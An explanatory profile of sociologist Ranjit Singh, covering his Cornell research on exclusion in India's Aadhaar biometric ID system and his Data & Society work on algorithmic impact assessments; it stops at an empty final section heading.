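# Ranjit Singh: from Cornell's science and technology studies to Data &amp; Society's AI on the Ground program

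## Who is Ranjit Singh, and what was he trained to study at Cornell?

Ranjit Singh is a qualitative sociologist who studies how people live with the databases and algorithms that institutions use to make decisions about them. He directs the AI on the Ground program at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. His team studies AI systems where people use them. According to Data & Society's *Program Director, AI on the Ground*, he holds a PhD in science and technology studies from Cornell University. His dissertation was about Aadhaar, India's national identification system, which links a 12-digit number to a resident's fingerprints, irises, photograph and basic personal details.

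Little about Singh's life before Cornell is public. Neither Data & Society's profiles nor *Ranjit Singh*, a short biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, mentions an earlier degree or job. But *Seeing Like an Infrastructure* (Singh and Jackson, 2021), a paper he wrote with Steven Jackson of Cornell's Department of Information Science, mentions that Singh is an Indian citizen who had been researching Indian government programs for the past ten years. That would put the start of his research around 2011, about four years before his fieldwork on Aadhaar. The paper doesn't say where he was then or who employed him.

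### Science and technology studies

Science and technology studies (STS) is the academic field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. In a footnote to *Give Me a Database and I Will Raise the Nation-State*, Singh (2019) notes the field's long interest in how societies shape their technologies while those technologies help to build nation-states. His first example is Wiebe Bijker's work on dikes. Building a dike requires political decisions about how high it should be, who pays for it, and whose fields may flood. The dike then determines where people can live and what sort of public authority they need to keep the water out.

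People come to STS from several disciplines. When Cornell's STS department advertised a postdoctoral position on data science and society, it listed sociology, anthropology, law, media studies and information science as related fields. Some universities also teach STS to people who will never do research in it. MIT's 2019–2020 report *Program in Science, Technology, and Society* describes the aim as teaching scientists and engineers to engage with the social and cultural side of their work.

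The laboratory study, an old STS method in which a researcher watches scientists at work much as an anthropologist might watch a village, clearly influenced Singh. The title of his 2019 article plays on "Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World", a 1983 essay by the French scholar Bruno Latour about Louis Pasteur. Pasteur brought the anthrax microbe into his laboratory, learned to weaken it there, and took a vaccine back to the farms. Latour argued that laboratories gain power when scientists shrink a large, messy problem into something they can handle on a bench, then make the result work at full size again. If they succeed, everyone with that problem must go through them, a position STS scholars call an "obligatory passage point". Singh applied this idea to a database, studying how Aadhaar's designers tried to make their number the point through which Indian services would have to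 pass.

### Infrastructure and torque

Within STS, Singh works in infrastructure studies. In this field, infrastructure includes pipes and roads but also data infrastructure, meaning databases and the rules, devices and routine work around them, on which other services come to depend. Much of the vocabulary comes from Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, whose list of infrastructure's features Singh and Jackson go through. On that list, infrastructure is part of what people already do, reaches beyond any single site, and depends on standards and on whatever was installed earlier. Knowing how to use it is part of belonging to a group, and people stop noticing it until it breaks.

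A household, for example, fills a kettle without thinking about the pumping station. When the tap runs dry, people soon notice the pumps, valves, billing office and repair crew. Breakdowns are therefore useful to researchers because they reveal arrangements that nobody would have thought to mention in an earlier interview.

What counts as background also depends on the person. In Star's example, most people entering a building barely notice a staircase, but it is an obstacle to someone in a wheelchair. Singh and Jackson connect this to feminist philosophy of science, where Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding argued that people always know the world from some particular position. A designer, a clerk and a welfare claimant may give three different accounts of the same database. A researcher in this tradition collects these accounts and is wary of treating the designer's as the true one.

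In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Star wrote about people whom a classification fits badly. They used "torque", the engineer's word for a twisting force, to describe what happens to people whose bodies and several identities do not line up with the categories an institution uses. Singh and Jackson repeat the book's example from apartheid South Africa. A woman of Indian origin, whom the state classed as Asian, might marry a man it classed as coloured. She could live with him in a coloured zone, but could work or go to school only in an Asian one.

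This can happen even when every entry in the woman's file is correct under the state's rules. Rules that looked consistent on paper conflicted when applied to her, making her daily life unworkable. The concept is useful for identifying this problem, which an audit comparing the file with the rules would miss. But it has no unit or threshold, so an official cannot use it to determine which of two registration forms will hurt fewer people.

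Star also described how people end up in what she called residual categories, the "none of the above" box or its equivalent. They may fit two categories on a form that accepts only one, or the form may have no place for them. Nobody may have registered them, or a clerk may disbelieve them or enter their information incorrectly. A better form would help with some of these problems but not with a clerk's disbelief or mistakes, which is one reason scholars in this field study clerks as well as software. Singh and Jackson add that the people who most need to be seen by an institution often have the hardest time being seen.

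One of Singh's titles uses the word "imbrication", which Martha Lampland and Star explained by comparing infrastructure to a good dry-stone wall. Such a wall stands because its uneven stones overlap and hold one another without cement. Databases also overlap, but only partly, so some people fall into the gaps and somebody has to keep adjusting how the databases fit together. Engineers often leave this out when they draw data systems as a neat stack of layers.

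### Fieldwork

Singh's method is ethnography, which involves observing and talking with people over a long period in the places where they live or work. Because a national database isn't confined to one place, Singh followed it from site to site. Anthropologists call this multi-sited ethnography, as distinct from the textbook case of one anthropologist studying one village.

He began with government reports, legal documents and news stories about how Aadhaar was supposed to work. Most of the original design team had left the government by then, and he found them at their new startups in Bengaluru. In Delhi he went to the offices of the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, and to service outlets, activist organizations and the Supreme Court. He joined Right to Food activists, who track India's subsidized grain program, on surveys in Chandigarh in 2015 and Delhi in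 2016. He also sat in on NGO meetings about Aadhaar in Delhi and Ranchi.

The work ran in three rounds (June 2015 to January 2016, July 2016 to January 2017, and January to March 2018), eighteen months in all. It produced more than 100 interviews in English and Hindi with lawyers, activists, designers, staff of non-governmental organizations, and residents trying to get through Aadhaar's procedures. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer brought a list of topics but let the conversation stray from it. Singh and Jackson then used grounded theory, which develops general concepts from detailed descriptions of what happened instead of testing a hypothesis chosen at the start.

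One person cannot observe a system with more than a billion people in it, so Singh uses an approach from David Ribes, a researcher who studied large scientific infrastructures. Ribes noticed that any very large project employs people to cope with its size, using surveys, statistics, standards and meetings. An ethnographer can observe those people and tools. Singh also draws on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people make their activities look orderly and planned to one another. Aadhaar's designers described their work as building an hourglass, with the Aadhaar number at the narrow waist, and Singh studied how that metaphor helped them organize the project. Studying the metaphor this way provides good evidence about the designers but weak evidence about how the system performs at a shop counter.

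I would trust eighteen months of this fieldwork to show in close detail how a person gets locked out of a service, but finding out how many people do would take a survey. Singh also did part of the work alongside activists and welfare organizations, who deal with these failures regularly, and that must have affected which stories he heard. Singh and Jackson are fairly open about this bias. Their paper concentrates on people whom Aadhaar serves badly, but they report interviewing many others for whom it works smoothly, and they mention that Singh has an Aadhaar number and has used it several times without trouble.

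### The doctoral record

The US National Science Foundation paid for fieldwork through Doctoral Dissertation Research Grant no. 1655753. An early result was *From Margins to Seams* (Singh and Jackson, 2017), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The conference was held in Denver in May 2017, between the second and third rounds of fieldwork. Two of the nouns in the paper's subtitle, "Imbrication, Inclusion, and Torque in the Aadhaar Identification Project", come from Star and her co-authors.

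Singh was the sole author of the 2019 article, which came out online that June in *South Asia: Journal of South Asian Studies* and listed Cornell's Department of Science and Technology Studies as his address. He wrote the 2021 paper with Jackson, a colleague from information science, and published it in a computing journal, the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. That journal's readers include people who design systems of the kind he studies, which may be why the paper sets out questions for designers and frontline officials as well as for scholars.

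Data & Society's profiles describe the subject of Singh's dissertation but don't give its exact title, the committee or the year of the degree. Singh's publications list him at Cornell in June 2019 and at Data & Society by October 2021, which fits a doctorate in about 2020. The acknowledgments in the 2021 paper name several scholars and two Cornell reading groups, one on infrastructure studies and one on science studies, but they don't show who sat on his committee.

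### The Digital Due Process Clinic

While at Cornell, Singh also did work closer to Ithaca. In September 2019 the university opened a Digital Due Process Clinic directed by Malte Ziewitz, an ethnographer and sociologist in the STS department. According to Harrington's *Malte Ziewitz Bio* (2021), Ziewitz had studied the search engine optimization industry, how British hospitals use patient feedback, and how people try to repair damaged credit scores.

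Due process is the legal principle that an authority must follow fair procedures, such as giving notice and a hearing, before it takes something away from a person. A small business pushed down in search rankings gets neither. The clinic is modeled on those in law schools, where students learn by working on real people's cases under supervision. Ziewitz (2021) explains in *Website*, a short note on the project, that he brought this model to the social sciences. Teams of undergraduates from different disciplines document the experiences of people who feel mistreated by automated decision systems, and look for forms of relief outside the law. These people don't first have to prove that the system made an error, which would be hard for someone who cannot see how it works.

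The cases concern systems such as credit scores and search engine rankings, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *New Undergraduate Cornell Clinic Researches Automated Scoring Systems*. The student newspaper reports that Ziewitz wanted to use legal frameworks to research non-legal situations. One of the clinic's questions was how a person without access to a public relations expert might deal with bad reviews or an online backlash. Ziewitz's note gives no count of cases or outcomes, so it is hard to judge how much the clinic helped the people who came to it.

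An earlier Data & Society biography says Singh was involved in developing the clinic, but does not specify whether he designed the course, taught in it or handled cases. He and Ziewitz later wrote "Critical companionship: Some sensibilities for studying the lived experience of data subjects", which the bibliography dblp lists as a 2021 article in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Data subjects are the people whom the records describe. The topic is a practical one in the clinic, where a student who documents a stranger's dispute with a credit bureau is also there to help. The student wants to settle the dispute quickly but may learn more as a researcher the longer it lasts.

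## What did his research on Aadhaar find?

Singh found that Aadhaar works well for people with a fixed address, readable fingerprints and some experience with banks and phones. People without these can lose benefits they used to receive. He reported this in two papers based on his 2015–2018 fieldwork. The 2019 article is about the team that designed the system. The 2021 paper with Jackson is mostly about the people Aadhaar serves badly and the activists and NGO workers who help them.

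Many of the cases come from the Public Distribution System, through which the Indian government supplies subsidized grain to poor families. A family proves its entitlement with a ration card and collects the grain at a ration shop. A paper card used to be enough, but the government made Aadhaar mandatory for the program in February 2017.

### Enrollment, seeding and authentication

The first step is enrollment. An operator records ten fingerprints, both irises, a photograph, and the person's name, age, gender and address. The person must also show existing proof of identity and address. Software compares the new biometrics with every record in the database, and the Unique Identification Authority issues a number only if it finds no match.

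Elderly people and manual laborers often have fingerprints that scan poorly. Aadhaar's designers added iris scans to compensate, but cataracts and corneal scars can make those unreliable too. Devdatt, a former NGO fieldworker (the papers use pseudonyms), watched operators take four impressions of homeless people's fingers and keep the best one. He wondered what would happen if money later arrived in a bank account that the person couldn't access with those fingerprints.

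People with no papers could enroll through an "introducer" who vouched for them. By April 2015 the authority had issued 835 million Aadhaar numbers, but only about 210,000 (0.03%) went to people enrolled through introducers. Singh and Jackson describe why one Delhi NGO gave up the work. Its staff feared legal liability because each of them would end up vouching for thousands of people. Police then detained a fieldworker because his name was on an enrollment slip in a dead homeless person's pocket.

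The 0.03% figure covers only one route into Aadhaar, though critics took it as a sign that the system did little for people without identity documents. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) cite a national survey in which Aadhaar was the first ID of any kind for 8% of people, in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*. By 2019, 95% of adults had an Aadhaar number.

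The second step, seeding, adds the Aadhaar number to a person's record in another database, such as the ration list or a bank's accounts. Software can sometimes do this by matching names and addresses, but this is difficult, so officials usually ask people to bring in their numbers. For rations, every family member's number goes into one family record. Officials then treat the seeded records as "unique" and the rest as "duplicates" or "ghosts" (beneficiaries who don't exist).

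Seeding can also spread an existing error to other records. The NGO in Delhi let homeless people enroll under its address in the south of the city. Chetan, another former fieldworker, pointed out that a man who had slept in North Delhi for twenty years might then have to vote and collect his grain in South Delhi.

Authentication, the last step, happens whenever someone claims a service. The person gives their Aadhaar number along with a fingerprint, a one-time password or some personal details, and the system compares these with the one record under that number. At a ration shop, this usually means pressing a finger on a reader attached to a point-of-sale machine. The machine, the internet connection and the state's servers all have to work at that moment.

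### The designers and their hourglass

Enrollment was the designers' hardest computing problem. If software checks each newcomer against everyone already enrolled, the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the population, reaching about 500 quadrillion for a billion people. In mid-2009 a biometrics expert warned the team that these checks would need thousands of million-dollar computers.

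Singh explains that they got around this by dividing the search among thousands of ordinary servers, which can work at the same time because no comparison depends on the result of another. The team chose standard hardware from several suppliers over custom machines from a single vendor. It used open-source software for almost everything except the biometric matching, where it connected three companies' proprietary algorithms through a common interface. This let the authority compare the algorithms' cost and performance and avoid depending on any one vendor. Earlier government projects had typically bought a complete system from outside contractors.

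This gave the system its hourglass shape. The authority controls the narrow waist, which is the number and the service that verifies it. Below the waist, manufacturers compete to supply scanners, and above it, agencies build services that need to check identity. One team member told Singh that they learned the term only later, from a professor. The hourglass is therefore partly a neat description applied afterward by people who remembered the project fondly.

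The designers did think about exclusion. Some officials wanted to collect blood group and caste during enrollment, but the team cut the list to four personal details. "The more questions we ask, the more filter criteria we are putting," said Kairav, who worked on the data architecture. They also worried about careless enrollment. Outside agencies employed the operators, so the software logged every screen they opened and every correction they made. The authority sent back reports on the best and worst performers, and some of the worst had to leave.

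This experience led the designers to a larger idea, that government itself should be a platform. They contrasted it with a "pipe", in which the state runs a service from end to end. In the grain program, for example, the central government buys, stores and moves the grain, and the states distribute it. Under the platform version, the government would pay cash into a bank account and leave the rest to the market. Singh sees a trade-off, because the platform is more open but gives the government less assurance that the subsidy is spent on food. He also notes that even a 1% error rate in a service used by all Indians would affect about 13 million people.

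### What "resolution" means

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott argued that governments simplify people and places so that officials can understand and control them from the center. Permanent surnames, for example, made people easier to track in written records. Singh and Jackson accept much of this but think it overstates the power of planners. Clerks and shopkeepers also decide how a person is counted, and people often work hard to be counted. Migrants in India use identity documents to claim welfare and to protect themselves from police harassment.

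Singh's research on Aadhaar examines how a person appears in a database from the positions of the designer, the clerk and the citizen, an approach called "seeing like an infrastructure". It found a spectrum of "resolution" in how databases represent people, much as a weak telescope shows Jupiter as a small round dot and a better one shows its red spot. Some people's data is complete and accurate enough for an institution to serve them, while "low-resolution citizens" have data that is missing, wrong or in the wrong category.

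Higher resolution can harm people. It makes surveillance easier, and a detailed criminal record can keep a former prisoner out of work, so some people have good reasons to avoid being recorded in detail.

Singh and Jackson identify three mechanisms that set a person's resolution. Registration turns a person into data. Each extra question adds detail but shuts out people who can't answer it. Circulation moves the data, including any errors, between databases. Interpretation gives the data meaning, for example when an official or a program treats an unseeded record as a duplicate. All three occur in enrollment, seeding and authentication.

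The metaphor covers several different problems. A record can be detailed and wrong, and a person with a perfect record can still be denied grain because a server is down. The remedies differ, so an official would need to know which problem a "low-resolution" person has. Like torque, the concept also has no unit of measurement. The paper still won a Best Paper Award at CSCW 2021, a conference on technology and group work, and a second recognition for its contribution to diversity and inclusion, according to Data & Society's *Postdoctoral Scholar Ranjit Singh To Receive CSCW 2021 Best Paper Award* (2021).

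### The missing column in Delhi

The Delhi government tried out fingerprint authentication in 42 ration shops in early 2016. That August, a Right to Food activist whom the paper calls Suhaani told Singh what she had seen in the data. The records had three columns:

1. People who came to the shop, matched and got their grain.
2. People who came, failed to match and got nothing.
3. People who never came.

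The second column was empty for all 42 shops, so the error rate came out at 0%. This was hard to believe, since by her account even the Unique Identification Authority claimed a rate of 5%. When the activists asked about it, the food department said the software had a problem and captured only the first and third columns.

Suppose 1,000 people come to a shop and the machine rejects 50 of them, a failure rate of 5%. If the software doesn't save failed attempts, the records show 950 successes and no failures, and the 50 people appear to have stayed at home. The department planned to cancel the ration cards of everyone recorded as not having come between January and July, assuming they didn't want the grain, but some of them had gone to the shop and left with nothing.

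This is one activist's account, and she is also our source for the department's answer. Still, a zero error rate across 42 shops is good evidence that the count was flawed. Suhaani described the cancellations as a plan, while Singh and Jackson write that Delhi did remove such people from the program, though they don't say how many.

Later events in Delhi make the story more plausible. Another activist recalled that only about 20 of the 42 shops were still in the pilot at the end, because the machines elsewhere didn't work. When the whole city switched over in January 2018, breakdowns excluded more than 100,000 beneficiaries within a month, and the government withdrew the system within three months. Researchers from the Indian School of Business blamed Delhi's outdated ration servers, not Aadhaar itself, but beneficiaries were excluded either way.

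The missing column could also distort national figures. In July 2018 the central government reported that 13 states were distributing more than 90% of their grain through biometric authentication. If officials strike off people who fail the check, that percentage rises. Singh and Jackson raise this as a possibility but don't show how much of the 90% it explains.

### Cash in Chandigarh

In September 2015 Chandigarh replaced subsidized grain with cash, which it paid into the Aadhaar-linked bank account of the eldest woman in each family. At the start of 2016 the local food department reported that 24.8% of eligible families had not received their payments, because officials had not properly seeded their Aadhaar numbers in their bank accounts.

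By March 2017, official records showed that fewer than 1% of transfers failed, but researchers from the University of California, San Diego found that about 20% of beneficiaries reported receiving nothing. Both figures could be accurate, because a bank records a success when money reaches an account, even if the family is checking a different one. In the activists' December 2015 survey, which Singh joined, some people were checking the wrong account and others hadn't checked at all. One elderly couple, Shravan and Rekha, had received no cash, their ration shop had closed, and the canisters in which Rekha used to keep their food were empty.

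The same San Diego study contains the best evidence in the program's favor. Between January 2016 and March 2017, the share of beneficiaries who preferred cash to grain rose from 35% to 65%. People who got the money liked being able to choose better grain. This is evidence about cash more than about fingerprints, but it means the couple's experience was not typical of how people came to feel about the change.

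### How many people does this affect?

Interviews can uncover a fault that official records hide, as in Delhi, but they can't establish a rate, because that requires a sample that includes people who have no reason to talk to an activist. The rates in the 2021 paper come from governments and other researchers.

The economist Muralidharan and two fellow economists reviewed studies that tried to sample representative populations. In a 2019 national survey, 2.5% of respondents had lost access to a key welfare service because of Aadhaar, and homeless and third-gender people were disproportionately affected. Other causes excluded more people. The exclusion rate for rations was 1.5% because of Aadhaar and 3.2% for other reasons, while for the rural jobs program the rates were 1% and 31%. About 92% of people were at least somewhat satisfied with Aadhaar, as were 67% of those it had excluded from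 a service. The economists still considered the harm unacceptable, since 2% of India's population is more than 20 million people.

They also ran two large randomized studies. Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric smartcards (an offline system separate from Aadhaar) for pensions and rural wages, starting in some areas two years before others. Leakage, the money that went missing on its way to workers, fell by 41% in the jobs program. Workers got paid sooner, and 90% of them preferred the new system. The state never made the card compulsory for payment, and it gave officials wide discretion to override a failed match.

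Jharkhand, which began introducing Aadhaar authentication in its ration shops in 2016, did worse. Fingerprint checks alone didn't reduce leakage, because a dealer can scan the right finger and still hand over too little grain. People made more wasted trips, and those who hadn't linked their ration cards to Aadhaar lost about 10% of their benefits. In July 2017 the state began cutting each shop's supply to match its recorded transactions, and the value of grain it sent out fell by 31%. About 70% of that drop was reduced leakage, but the other 30% came out of legitimate families' rations. Nearly two million people lost access to their grain at some point.

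The economists attributed the difference mainly to priorities: Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, and Jharkhand wanted to save money. This fits Singh's account of how exclusion happens but makes exclusion look less inevitable. It also supports his suspicion of official records. Jharkhand's own data would have shown the whole 31% as savings, and only household surveys revealed whose losses made up part of it.

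Officials there had heard about exclusion from Right to Food activists, but many thought the activists were exaggerating a few cases because they opposed Aadhaar. In Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, political leaders almost scrapped a program that was working after local officials who could no longer skim wages passed on complaints about malfunctions. In both states, it took a survey to establish how common the problems were.

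### Aadhaar in welfare in 2026

Aadhaar now covers almost the whole ration program. In 2018, 85.6% of ration cards were linked to Aadhaar, and about two-thirds of ration shops had biometric machines. In July 2026 the government put these figures at 99.7% and 99.8%, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, reported that buyers of subsidized cooking gas would also need biometric authentication for refills from October 1.

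Officials have also added alternatives for when a fingerprint check fails. To help elderly people and laborers, one district put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). Anyone who has had a lens put in since enrolling must update their Aadhaar record before using the scanners. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that on October 14 the social justice ministry, which does not run the ration program, issued rules that let people use other documents if they have no Aadhaar number or the biometric check fails.

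That program is now repeating something close to the Delhi pilot on a far larger scale. The central government planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). The first phase targets cards unused for six months, according to the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Some of the holders will have died or moved away, and some may never have existed. Others may have failed the fingerprint check at the shop, and officials can't identify them without a record of failed attempts.

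Holders have three months to reactivate their cards through e-KYC, an electronic identity check. Ration-card holders in Mysuru already faced a September 30 deadline for the same check, and people there were lining up outside the Aadhaar center at 7 a.m., according to Star of Mysore's *Ration card e-KYC* (2026).

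## How did he join Data &amp; Society, and what did he write with his main collaborators?

Singh was at Data & Society by May 2021, and his first post there in public records is postdoctoral scholar. The institute is an independent nonprofit that studies the social effects of data and automation. The technology scholar danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, founded it. It announced its first class of fellows in June 2014 (Data & Society, 2014). By late 2020 it was recruiting an eighth class and had several research initiatives, including one on labor, one on health data and one called AI on the Ground.

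Data & Society's *Job Opening* (2020) described AI on the Ground as an ethnographic team working in medicine, farming, retail, and government and humanitarian programs. The team believed that researchers could fully understand an AI system's consequences only by talking to the people whose lives and work it affected. Singh had studied Aadhaar in much the same way.

The notice sought a researcher or postdoctoral scholar to lead the AI Safety International Casebook. Singh was probably finishing his doctorate at about that time, but no public source shows that he got the job or worked on the casebook, and his start date at Data & Society isn't public. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, a conference paper from May 2021, is the firmest early evidence that he was there, since it lists him as a co-author with a Data & Society email address (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021).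 The same group dated another manuscript September 29, 2020, so he may have been working with them by then. In October 2021 Data & Society called him a postdoctoral scholar on the AI on the Ground team, where he later became a senior researcher and then director.

### The four collaborators

Madeleine Clare Elish led the team in its early years. She is an anthropologist with a doctorate from Columbia and has done fieldwork in the Air Force, the driverless car industry and emergency healthcare, according to a biography attached to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Essays on Data & Society Points* (2016). She did most of her share of the impact assessment work while still a program director at Data & Society, and had moved to Google Research by May 2021.

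Jacob Metcalf has a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Santa Cruz. He studies how affected communities can gain power over the way companies design AI systems and document their consequences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page on Metcalf lists him as the leader of AI on the Ground, but its page on Singh lists Singh as the leader, so Metcalf's page is probably out of date about his role.

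Emanuel Moss, also an anthropologist, was at Data & Society and the City University of New York's Graduate Center in 2021. An undated author profile on SSRN, a repository for research papers, now lists him at the University of Virginia. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who trained in communications, split her time in 2021 between Data & Society and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. She and Elish had already written a study of how hospitals fit AI into clinical care.

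### Three works in one year

The five published three works on algorithmic impact assessment in 2021. In March, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) presented *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The May paper, for AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, made six observations about what such assessments can and can't do. The longest work, Data & Society's 60-page report *Assembling Accountability*, followed on June 29. In it, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) set out a framework for judging any proposed assessment.

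Each work has a different first author, and Singh is listed third or fourth on all of them. None of them shows who wrote which part, so the arguments are best credited to the group. The Knight First Amendment Institute credits Singh with leading a project on impact assessments, while Data & Society says only that he "led and contributed to" a list of projects that includes this one. The acknowledgments in the June report thank Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar who helped launch the project before leaving for a university post.

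### Impacts and harms

An algorithmic impact assessment is a process for identifying how an algorithmic system affects people and who is accountable for those effects. The idea comes from older kinds of assessment, and the group compared five of them. Cities estimate how a new development will affect their budgets, developers estimate how a project will affect the environment, and some companies examine their effects on human rights. The other two deal with personal data.

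The group concluded from this comparison that people construct an "impact" by deciding what to count and how to measure it. The result stands in for the harm that people suffer. In their example, a hiring algorithm has different error rates for men and women. The difference is the impact, and unfair exclusion from the job is the harm.

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. An auditor can calculate the gap of ten percentage points, and the company can promise to close it. But the company could do so by wrongly rejecting more men, which would eliminate the measured impact without making the women any better off.

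Institutions still need measures of this kind because they can't compare or act on thousands of separate experiences. In 2016 Menlo Park, California, was considering a large mixed-use development. Its consultants converted the likely effects on schools, policing and other services into a single figure, the effect on the city's budget. This let the council compare very different effects, but the figure included only the part of each that had a price.

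Facebook's assessment in Myanmar had a more serious gap. In 2018 the company hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to examine its role in the violence there, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and standard of living, but Moss and colleagues point out that the report never used the word "refugee" or any common synonym. Metcalf and colleagues warn that algorithmic assessments could also use measures that make sense to an organization but are too far from what people experience.

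The group also argues that impacts and accountability are "co-constructed", meaning each depends on the other. Watkins and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which lenders wanted for judging debts but landlords and insurers now use too. If a landlord turns someone away because of a score, the effect could be attributed to the landlord, the company that calculated the score, or the lender that supplied the data. Until someone decides who is responsible, the lost apartment may not appear in anyone's assessment.

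### When the system works as specified

Facial recognition shows why measuring errors isn't enough to find algorithmic harm. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, jail time and a damaged reputation, and a more accurate system would make fewer of these mistakes. But even an accurate system can discourage people from attending a protest, and the authorities often aim facial recognition at minority communities they have watched for generations. Better accuracy doesn't help these people and may make their situation worse.

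A system can do harm by failing to meet its specification or by meeting it, which Moss and colleagues call the "specification dilemma." A technical audit normally compares a system with a benchmark, which works well for finding failures but poorly for questioning the system's purpose. The group therefore wants social scientists, community advocates and labor organizers to join engineers in assessments. It also wants assessors to pay members of affected communities for their expertise.

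Their best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores calls about suspected child abuse. The score estimates how likely a similar child would be to face a major abuse investigation or enter foster care within a year. One research team audited the predictions for racial bias. Two ethicists reviewed the program and assumed that a high score would mostly bring families help. Virginia Eubanks, who interviewed families for her book *Automating Inequality*, found that some avoided asking for help because they feared another contact with the agency would raise their score.

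Auditing the predictions alone would not have revealed this. The group still considers the county's process exemplary, and Eubanks accepts that it is probably a best case for machine learning in social services, which makes the example more persuasive. The reviewers were competent and had unusually good access, yet their accounts differ so much that they could be describing different programs. Nobody had the authority to decide what the county should do about the disagreement.

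### Actors and forums

The group takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In a 2007 article, he described accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

In one example from environmental assessment, in 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko, the actor, needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, the forum. Consultants studied the air, soil, water and wildlife, then compared the company's plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The public could read their findings and comment. The bureau could have refused the permit or demanded changes, but it issued one after weighing conservation against energy production. One of the six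 observations Watkins and colleagues make is that assessing impacts doesn't necessarily mean addressing harms.

In Myanmar, by contrast, Facebook commissioned the assessment and then decided how to respond, so it was both actor and forum. Moss and colleagues conclude that voluntary audits and promises of transparency may be useful but aren't accountability, since a company can look honestly for problems and still decide for itself which ones to fix.

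Outside auditors have the opposite problem. ProPublica's journalists used historical records from Broward County, Florida, to investigate COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. They could draw public attention to the program but couldn't compel its maker, Northpointe, to change it. Companies can also answer such audits with design details that the auditors couldn't see.

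A forum with legal powers may still fail to use them. The US National Science Foundation's repository lists the May paper as *Governing with Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, with the abstract of a different paper on this problem. According to that abstract, the forum must itself answer to the public, usually through the courts. People harmed by algorithms often lack documents and struggle to show that they have the right to sue, and courts may not recognize the harm.

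### The ten components

*Assembling Accountability* breaks impact assessment into ten components, which the group found in all five of the older kinds:

1. **Sources of legitimacy:** the law or accepted norm behind the assessment.
2. **Actors and forum:** who answers to whom.
3. **Catalyzing event:** what triggers an assessment.
4. **Time frame:** whether it happens before or after the system goes into use.
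5. **Public access:** who can see the findings and the evidence.
6. **Public consultation:** whose views the assessors seek.
7. **Method:** how they look for effects and measure them.
8. **Assessors:** who does the work.
9. **Impacts:** what they measure.
10. **Harms and redress:** what people suffer and how they can get a remedy.

Legitimacy comes first because a company can ignore a forum's questions unless a law or strong public norm gives the forum power. The trigger matters too, because companies are likely to arrange their work to fit any broad exemption.

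Watkins and colleagues discuss at length the trade-off in choosing when to assess a system. Before launch, developers can still change the design, but assessors have to predict its effects. After launch, assessors can interview people and measure results, but the system may already have harmed some of those people. Timing is harder for software than for a gas well because developers keep updating software, so an assessment from January may describe a system that no longer exists in June. Early records remain useful because a later investigator will need to know what the developers chose and why.

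Consultation can also fail. An agency may hold a comment period because the rules require one and then ignore the comments. People with the most at stake may be unable to take unpaid time off to attend a meeting, or may not know that the system affects them. Even a well-attended process can end in a calculation that accepts severe harm to a few people in exchange for small benefits to many. According to Watkins and colleagues, minority communities living near polluting projects have received too little attention because of this reasoning.

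### Why there is no single model

The group deliberately does not recommend one arrangement of these components. A hiring tool and a child welfare program come under different authorities and affect different communities, so a procedure that suits one may miss the main harms of the other. The co-construction argument also supports this choice, because what to measure becomes clear only as people work out who is responsible. The group has a political reason as well, since whoever writes a universal procedure decides whose evidence counts, and the group wants affected communities to have a part in that decision.

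Moss and colleagues set three conditions instead of offering a model. Assessors should keep their measures as close as possible to actual harms, a broad range of people should help arrange the components, and the process should deal with the known ways each component fails.

The obvious objection is that a regulator can't enforce a set of good questions. If the law leaves the method open, companies will choose methods that suit them and end up assessing themselves. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar, has made a similar criticism of privacy law, though not of this framework. Watkins and colleagues cite him among critics who say that impact assessments can make self-regulation look more accountable than it is. The group shares the worry, and the failure modes it lists include a forum that lets companies define what compliance means.

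Its examples suggest that a fixed procedure wouldn't solve the problem. Canada requires federal agencies to complete a standard electronic questionnaire, which turns their answers into a risk score. But each agency assesses itself, and no outside forum judges the answers. Canada's defense department decided it didn't need to complete one for a hiring-diversity application because the software didn't make the final decision. The group also points out that US environmental assessment began with a general mandate. Over the following decades, experts, agencies and courts worked out what counted as adequate, and by 2020 a court could find the review of the Dakota Access Pipeline inadequate.

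This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a standard form is enough, but it is weaker on enforcement. The environmental system took decades of expensive lawsuits to develop, and Moss and colleagues concede that US courts have not reliably protected minority communities under it. They also ask when an assessment is complete enough but offer no test. A legislator could use the ten components to find gaps in a bill, but would still have to supply the deadlines, thresholds and penalties.

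### The rules since 2021

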